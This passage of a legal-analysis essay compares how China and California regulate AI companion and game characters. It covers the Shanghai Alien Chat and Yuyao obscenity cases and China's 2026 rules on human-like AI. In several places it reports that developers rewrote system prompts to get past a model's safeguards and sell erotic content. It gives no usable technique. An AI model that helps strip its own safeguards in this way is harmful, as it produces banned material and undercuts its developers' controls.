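The main evidence came from a random sample of 150 paying users. Police assessed 12,495 segments of their chats and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users, which made it hard for the developers to blame a few determined people. However, the sample left out the four-fifths of users who never paid, and people who wanted erotica may have been more likely to pay.

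The share is close to the estimates for fiction on ChatGPT and AI Dungeon, so a high proportion of sexual text doesn't by itself show that a developer set out to sell pornography.

The court therefore needed evidence of intent, which it found in the system prompts. On appeal, the developers said they had changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and more emotional, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The first court had also criticised their safety review, which covered characters' backgrounds but not what users typed or what the model wrote. The equivalent in AI Dungeon would be rating a scenario but running no filter during play.

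Beijing News (2026) reports that Shanghai's No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first appeal hearing in January to consider whether an expert should explain the technology, and held a second in May. In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the court kept both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit.

### Who produced the text

The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police detained one of the developers on suspicion of producing obscene materials. Prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating them and for illegally using an information network, but at trial they charged only dissemination. The first court convicted for production, and the appeal court convicted for both production and dissemination. Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, which ComplexDiscovery identifies as the basis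 of the case, sets the same penalties for both acts, so the change didn't require a different sentence.

Neither label fits perfectly. "Producing" suggests an author, but the developers never saw most of the scenes, which didn't exist until a user typed something. "Disseminating" suggests spreading material to other people, but each conversation went only to the user who asked for it. Neither newspaper gives the appeal court's reasons for combining the two.

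A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, gave a fuller answer in a separate case that Legal Daily (2026) describes. A programmer named Zheng, who had worked for a large Chinese games company, and five others had rewritten a model's system prompts to get past its safeguards. Their customers picked a character, paid for erotic chat and spent points on pictures. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and took in about $24,000. The court sentenced all six to terms of between three years and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed.

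The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced. It found a direct causal link between the defendants' work and the obscene material.

This reasoning is persuasive when applied to people who deliberately broke a model's safeguards and sold the result. But every story game gives players a technical framework, even one whose filter misses only one explicit paragraph in 10,000. Both courts stressed that the developers had overcome the model's limits, so a studio that left those limits in place would have a much better defence. Neither case settles what happens to a studio that uses an open-weight model trained without such limits.

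Latitude came close to the opposite answer in 2021, when it banned some players for sentences its own model had written. But the user and the developer can both be responsible, the user for asking for a scene and the developer for running a service that reliably supplies it.

Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in the Yuyao case, also said that courts should adjust sentences for the way AI works by distinguishing mass production from generation on request, and public distribution from private exchanges, and by discounting totals that are high only because generation is easy. That seems right. Zheng's service made about 15 pictures for every dollar it earned, so the number of pictures is a poor measure of the scale of the business.

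### China's rules on human-like AI

Developers in China also face administrative rules, which apply even if nobody commits a crime. Five government bodies issued the interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, has published a full translation.

The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude services such as customer support, education and work assistants if these involve no such interaction. The measures neither name games nor exempt them. Inven Global's *China Announces Total Ban on 'Emotional Exchange' with AI* says that "smart NPCs" are covered, which is plausible for a character like Corin but not for Marta. The headline is wrong about a total ban, because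 adults may still have virtual partners and the measures encourage companionship services for elderly people.

For minors the rules are much stricter than California's:

- No provider may offer a minor a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship.
- Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, with time limits and reminders of reality.
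- Guardians must be able to block particular characters, limit spending and receive safety alerts.

Some rules apply to users of every age. A service may not generate content that spreads obscenity, pornography or violence. It may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it must let them leave without trying to keep them talking. Read literally, the rule on violence could apply to any fantasy game with combat, but it probably targets the promotion of violence rather than every depiction of it.

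Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check these assessments and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Where no other law sets a penalty, Chinese regulators can fine a provider that refuses to correct a serious problem up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if somebody's life or health suffers. A Californian court could award more than that for 29 violations at the minimum rate. But the Chinese regulators can also order the service to stop, which would cost most companies far more than the fine.

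### The same characters under both systems

| Character | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, who talks only about her shop | Exempt | Outside the measures |
| Corin, a chaste sweetheart who talks only about the game | Exempt if he truly can't leave the subject | Probably covered, and barred to minors as a virtual partner |
| Corin, if he also asks about the player's life | Probably a companion, with notices and a crisis protocol | Covered, and barred to minors |
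| Vesna, who describes sex in detail | Lawful for adults, with the same duties if she counts as a companion | Barred, with a risk of prison for the developers |

California's exemption depends on what a character talks about, while China's measures depend on whether the emotional exchange continues. In the second row, a 15-year-old who spends 40 hours winning Corin's affection may become attached to him even if he never mentions the world outside the game. California's exemption doesn't account for that. China's measures do, but they could also apply to a harmless subplot in a game for teenagers.

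Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* makes a similar comparison, noting that China treats emotional dependency as a risk in itself, regardless of what the chatbot says. Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that American laws let users make their own decisions about relationships and bear the consequences, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin says China regards users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Xin was writing about a draft of China's rules and gives California a little too little credit for its added duties toward minors, but describes the treatment of adults well.

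### The objections to China's approach

China's rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Just Security reports that the country's two largest AI platforms closed their customised characters on the day the measures took effect, with ten days' notice. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, names Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao among the services that suspended such features. Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, describes Li Linlin, 24, who exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye and cried for days after losing him.

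The measures didn't require any platform to take virtual partners away from adults. They do require advance notice when a service closes, which Replika's users didn't get in 2023. But a large company with many other products may find it easier to drop romantic characters than to identify every minor, watch for dependency and file safety assessments. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, had warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. A platform could have restricted new relationships while letting existing users keep theirs. This would also have addressed an argument that a defender of the rules might make, that Li's grief shows how strong such attachments become and that leaving the characters online would have created more of them.

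Dong and Wang (2026), two Chinese scholars, welcome the rules but criticise their definitions and say it isn't clear enough which companies the rules cover. If a studio rents its model from a vendor, for example, both companies help provide the character. Dong and Wang want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also want the rules to consider users' mental state, because a depressed adult may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old.

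Vagueness in the law matters more when the penalty is prison. A California studio that misjudges the game exemption may have to pay damages and add some notices, but the founders of a Chinese studio that misjudges what counts as obscene could go to prison for years. The courts found that the defendants in Shanghai and Yuyao had worked to defeat the model's safeguards, so the Chinese government can argue that they hadn't made an innocent mistake. But a studio also has to adjust its prompts when the model's love scenes are too prim to read well, and Alien Chat's developers said that this was all they had done. Chinese courts could make the law much clearer by stating which changes to a prompt are ordinary writing and which are a crime.
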